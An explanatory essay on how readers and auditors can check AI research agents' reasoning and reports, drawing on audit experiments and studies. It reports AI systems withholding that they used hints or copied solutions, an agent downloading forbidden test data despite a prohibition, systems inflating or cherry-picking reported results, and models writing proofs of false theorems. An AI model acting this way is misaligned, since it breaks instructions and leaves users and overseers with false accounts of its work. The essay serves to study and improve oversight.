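When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the reasoning and hid the raw text. Google and Anthropic later adopted summaries too. OpenAI wanted outside models with fully visible reasoning for its 2025 comparison, so it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking. Even professional evaluators can have restricted access. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, could read Astra's reasoning for two days but could not read Sol's.

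Research systems add another step between how an answer was reached and what the reader sees. Models write Kosmos's reports and Co-Scientist's ranked hypotheses as finished products for a reader, and the replies from DiscoveryAgent's audit agent are explanations given after the fact.

A model's reasoning may mention a hint that its final answer omits. Using a simple keyword search, Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Some of this gap does not indicate concealment, because the answer to a multiple-choice question may be little more than a letter. Young did not test summaries, which might keep or omit such admissions.

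Anthropic's test of copied solutions is closer to delegated work. Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks in which the solution was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. A copied fix can still work, but a user who believed the model had solved the problem would overestimate what it could do on the next one.

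To see what an omission means for a reader, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a suggestion in the request determined the model's choice. Assume also, for simplicity, that a model never mentions a suggestion it has ignored. With Young's keyword rates, finding no mention in the raw reasoning lowers the chance to

0.4 × 0.125 / (0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6) ≈ 8 per cent.

Finding no mention in the final answer lowers it only to

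0.4 × 0.714 / (0.4 × 0.714 + 0.6) ≈ 32 per cent.

Silence in the answer is therefore weak evidence that the suggestion had no effect.

OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, while the original reasoning was still in their context. Monitors learned more when they could read the new reasoning that these questions prompted than when they saw only the replies, which are all that a scientist using a closed product sees. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user. The experiment was preliminary and tried only a few forms of question.

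### Reasons for a hypothesis and results that can be rerun

An agent might recommend testing gene A before gene B and give as its reason that A is more active in the diseased tissue. The researcher can test whether A is more active by rerunning the analysis on the same data, but she has no comparable way to test whether this was why the agent chose A.

If she had mentioned in her request that she liked gene A, her remark may have determined the recommendation. The results on sycophancy suggest that the written reasoning might not show this, so she could mistake her own opinion for independent support. A better test is to repeat the request several times in new conversations, with the remark removed or with B in place of A, and see whether the recommendation changes. This applies the hint experiment to her own question, and she can do it without seeing any reasoning.

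Some systems avoid the problem for part of the work. Young describes a method in which the model translates a question into code and the computer runs the code to get the answer. The code then accurately shows how the computer reached the answer, as Adam's logical statements did, though the model may have mistranslated the question. The method does not work for judgements that nobody can put into symbols, such as whether a hypothesis is promising.

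For many decisions, the agent's real reason hardly matters. If gene A is more active in the diseased tissue, it is a reasonable candidate even if the agent picked it for some other reason. The reason matters more when the researcher has to rely on the agent's judgement that, for example, an idea is new or one analysis out of 20 is the right one to report. Rerunning the code will confirm the figure but not why the agent chose that analysis. The trace can at least show her the other 19, and she can compare their results herself.

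## Experiments on whether readers catch errors

A researcher can compare an agent's 20 analyses only if she finds them in the trace, and a long run can produce tens of thousands of lines of code. Most readers see only the report. To measure how much this matters, experimenters have planted errors in AI-written research and counted how many a person or a second model could find from each kind of record.

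### A model auditor with and without the trace

Queen and colleagues tested how well an audit agent finds false claims. DiscoveryAgent's users can question an agent of this kind between rounds. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on a project to classify stars that vary in brightness, and falsified 25 of them. Some changes inflated a number or a sample size, and others removed a caveat or described a validation that never took place. The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They repeated the test with five different selections of false claims.

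They scored the auditor by F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Some possible results for 25 false claims among 50 are as follows.

| Claims flagged | False claims among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
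| 25 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the full trace and 0.268 with the report alone, which is lower than the score for flagging everything. Only the label "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and an auditor without the records usually has no grounds for calling a plausible number false, so it probably used that label rarely, as in the last row of the table. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the report misled the auditor.

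The organisation of the records also mattered. Auditors did less well with the records of Kosmos and of a general coding agent, although both were extensive. One false claim raised a coverage figure in Kosmos's report from 44.3 to 58.7 per cent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary merely pointed to the file containing the true figure. All three auditors of the coding agent's work missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence for that warning was scattered across separate experiments.

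Each false claim in this test contradicted a record that contained the right answer. But if an agent makes its mistake during the analysis, the report and the trace agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. An audit of a DiscoveryAgent project in genetics found a mistake of this kind. The system needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose from a common ancestor by duplication, but it simply grouped genes whose names began with the same letters. The trace recorded this procedure accurately, but a reader needs to know some biology to see that it is wrong.

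### Eight reviewers with an hour each

Queen and colleagues also asked eight machine learning researchers to review an AI-written paper about DiscoveryAgent's autonomous protein run. They had planted 36 errors in the paper, leaving out any that were very easy or almost impossible to find. Four randomly chosen reviewers worked from the paper and the code, while the other four also had the stored records and the audit agent. Each reviewer had one hour.

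| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers without the audit agent found one planted error between them. Their other 20 findings were not necessarily false alarms, since some may have been genuine faults that nobody had planted. Even the reviewers with the audit agent each found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

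Eight reviewers are too few to establish the size of the benefit. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so even if every reviewer in one group had beaten every reviewer in the other, chance alone would produce that result one time in 70. One exceptional reviewer can also distort an average, since a reviewer who finds ten errors adds 2.5 to the mean of a group of four.

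Queen and colleagues also barred the reviewers who had only the paper and code from using any AI tools, so the study cannot separate the value of the trace from the value of having a model search it. A better comparison would give every reviewer a coding agent and only half of them the trace.

The audit agent sometimes raised false alarms. In one session it reported a statistical inconsistency, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure showing that the two numbers measured different things. The reviewer had to understand the paper well enough to object. The withdrawal is weak evidence that the reviewer was right, because models also accept wrong objections, as Schwartz found with Claude.

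### A written prohibition that failed

In the autonomous protein run, Queen and colleagues withheld the measured effects used in the final test and told DiscoveryAgent not to obtain them. It downloaded test data anyway. An audit agent traced the system's use of some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened.

The researchers restored the run to the end of its fifth round and continued it under technical controls that blocked known sources of the benchmark's results, restricted which files the system could reach, and ended any session that wrote outside its workspace. Later audits found no further access to the test data. Kosmos had also fetched the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet, so Queen and colleagues excluded it from the comparison of protein predictors.

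A prohibition in a prompt works only if the model recalls it, recognises the situations it covers and gives it enough weight at every step. A model may fail to recognise a file of predictions as test data, or may prioritise improving its score. A blocked address stays blocked in both cases. But researchers can block only the addresses they think of, and cutting off the internet altogether would also prevent an agent from searching the literature. The trace lets someone discover a violation that the blocks failed to prevent. In this case, it also allowed the researchers to keep the five sound rounds, because it showed where the problem began.

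### Faults that a finished paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that can write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task to prevent the systems from recalling answers from their training. Each system had to build a program that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

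In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80 or 70 per cent of the test labels, so a much higher score had to be wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of 20 runs and 97 per cent in another. It got these scores by using only part of the supplied data or inventing new data, not by looking at the test answers, and its papers did not always mention that the data had changed. A reader who did not know about the flipped labels would have seen an excellent result.

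In another test, Luo and colleagues examined which of several results AI systems choose to report. Researchers should make this choice without looking at the test scores, because picking the highest of several scores rewards luck and exaggerates how well the method works. Each system received five candidate projects, ranked by their performance on training and validation data. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores so that the lowest-ranked candidate had the highest score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49 per cent of trials afterwards. The system's paper would leave out the other four candidates.

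To find out what an auditor could detect, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault. Half the projects contained the fault.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 51 | 74 |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47 | 78 |
| Sound projects flagged | 44 | 30 |

(Per cent, averaged over the four kinds of fault.)

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding logs and code helped most with detecting leaks of test data into training, where accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80 per cent. But Luo and colleagues had created some of these leaks by hand and edited the logs to match, so the evidence may have been clearer than in a natural case.

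The false alarms would be a serious problem for a journal. If 100 of 1,000 submissions contained a certain fault, the auditor would flag 78 of them and 270 of the 900 sound papers, so only 22 per cent of the flagged papers would have the fault. A current model would probably do better, since GPT-5.6 Sol made few errors of either kind on DiscoveryAgent's records. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with any paper an AI system has produced.

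### Longer explanations and more confident readers

When readers have only the prose, its style can affect their judgement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations. The participants, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, estimated the probability that each answer was right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

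The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers did. Steyvers and colleagues therefore had the models begin each explanation with wording that matched the internal probability, such as an expression of doubt when the probability was low. Readers then got better at estimating the models' overall accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual explanations had evidently conveyed too little of the models' uncertainty.

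Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people more likely to follow the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones.

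Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to follow a wrong answer, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained any. Participants who saw an explanation, sources or both were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This may be the most worrying result for researchers who direct an agent by correcting it, because many corrections start with a question.

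Sources can create false confidence too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a 2023 experiment on fact-checking, people who read retrieved passages were more confident than those who read a model's explanation, whether they judged a claim correctly or wrongly. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links in a model's answer.

Explanations can also make readers think they understand the model itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

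These studies used older models, and their participants were not specialists reading about their own work. A specialist can check a fluent explanation against what they know, but even Schwartz at first missed the error in the central formula of his physics paper. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so trusting them is more often justified, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

### Proofs of false statements

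Sometimes the error comes from the researcher, and the model's prose makes it look sound. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested this with 504 mathematics competition problems. A model turned each problem into a plausible but false theorem, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined the result. One original problem was to prove that certain polynomials have at least one nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that they have none.

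GPT-5 produced a "proof" of the false statement in 29 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2 per cent. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, but some of it may be inability. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7 per cent when it could not. Instructing a model to disagree more freely will not help much if it cannot detect that a statement is false.

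Models failed up to 15.6 percentage points more often when the conversation made it appear that they had proposed the false theorem themselves. An agent that tests its own hypotheses is in a similar position. Petrov and colleagues also had two models choose the best of four attempts in a tournament, and the judging model often chose a false proof over an honest answer. This is another reason to be cautious about rankings like Co-Scientist's.

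Instructing the models to check the statement first helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate by 34.1 points. But most of the gains came from replies that proved the correct theorem without telling the user that her version was false. Somasekharan and colleagues saw the same silent repair with contradictory simulation requests.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) extends the test to research mathematics with 87 false statements adapted from the abstracts of recent papers. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it cannot prove it. The table compares the models' failures with their scores on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

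| Model | Olympiad score | False statements it claimed to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 95.5 |

(Per cent.)

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are almost equally good at olympiad problems, yet GPT-5.5 claimed to prove fewer than half as many false statements. The tendency to claim false proofs can change a lot between versions, and models released since May 2026 may do better still. The test used single requests, so it does not show whether a follow-up question would have exposed the false proofs.

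The wording "prove that" implies that the statement is true. A mathematician who is unsure can instead ask the model to prove or disprove it. She can also ask for a proof in Lean, but in the same tests GPT-5.5 proved only 17 per cent of 41 true research-level statements in Lean, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a statement is false.

### Illusions of understanding

A reader can catch every error in a report and still overestimate how well she understands the subject. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. As an Oracle it digests the literature, as a Surrogate it replaces human participants, as a Quant it analyses data too complex for people, and as an Arbiter it evaluates research. In each role, it promises to overcome human limits on productivity and objectivity.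 Messeri and Crockett argue that this promise makes scientists vulnerable to three illusions:

- The illusion of explanatory depth leads researchers to mistake the tool's knowledge for their own.
- The illusion of exploratory breadth leads them to believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis, when they are considering only those the tool can test.
- The illusion of objectivity leads them to overlook the point of view that a tool takes from its data and its makers.

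They fear that science will drift into monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest, so that "we produce more but understand less". In an interview with Scientific American, Crockett compared this with farming a single crop, which is efficient but leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to one pest. On this view, the danger would remain even if models produced no fabricated information. In the Yale University news release *Doing more but learning less* (2024), Crockett adds that replacing diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo progress towards including more perspectives in science.

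The evidence for Messeri and Crockett's argument, which they did not test experimentally, is still indirect. The people who tried to predict GPT-4's answers did have an illusion of understanding, but it concerned the model rather than a scientific subject. The worry about monocultures also has some support. GPT, Gemini and Claude all missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation, and Queen and colleagues cite research that found models produce very similar ideas across repeated requests.

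Chirag Shah's *In defense of (human-led) science* (2026) takes a similar position. He warns of a world with "papers but not understanding, discoveries but not discoverers", and argues that economic pressure will bring it about unless institutions deliberately protect human-led research.

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) want to translate aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise into objectives that a computer can pursue, without taking the human mind as the standard. An artificial scientist might then understand something that no person does. This does not answer Messeri and Crockett, who are concerned with what people understand. A computable measure of understanding would also be open to reward hacking.

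Scientists have always depended on knowledge they do not have themselves. A biologist can use a statistical test properly without being able to derive it. She has an illusion of understanding only if she misjudges what she could explain or check for herself. Models can also help people question results, as the audit agent seems to have done for its four reviewers. A researcher can test whether she has understood an agent's report by putting it aside, predicting how the result would change if she altered one assumption, and then asking the agent to run that analysis.
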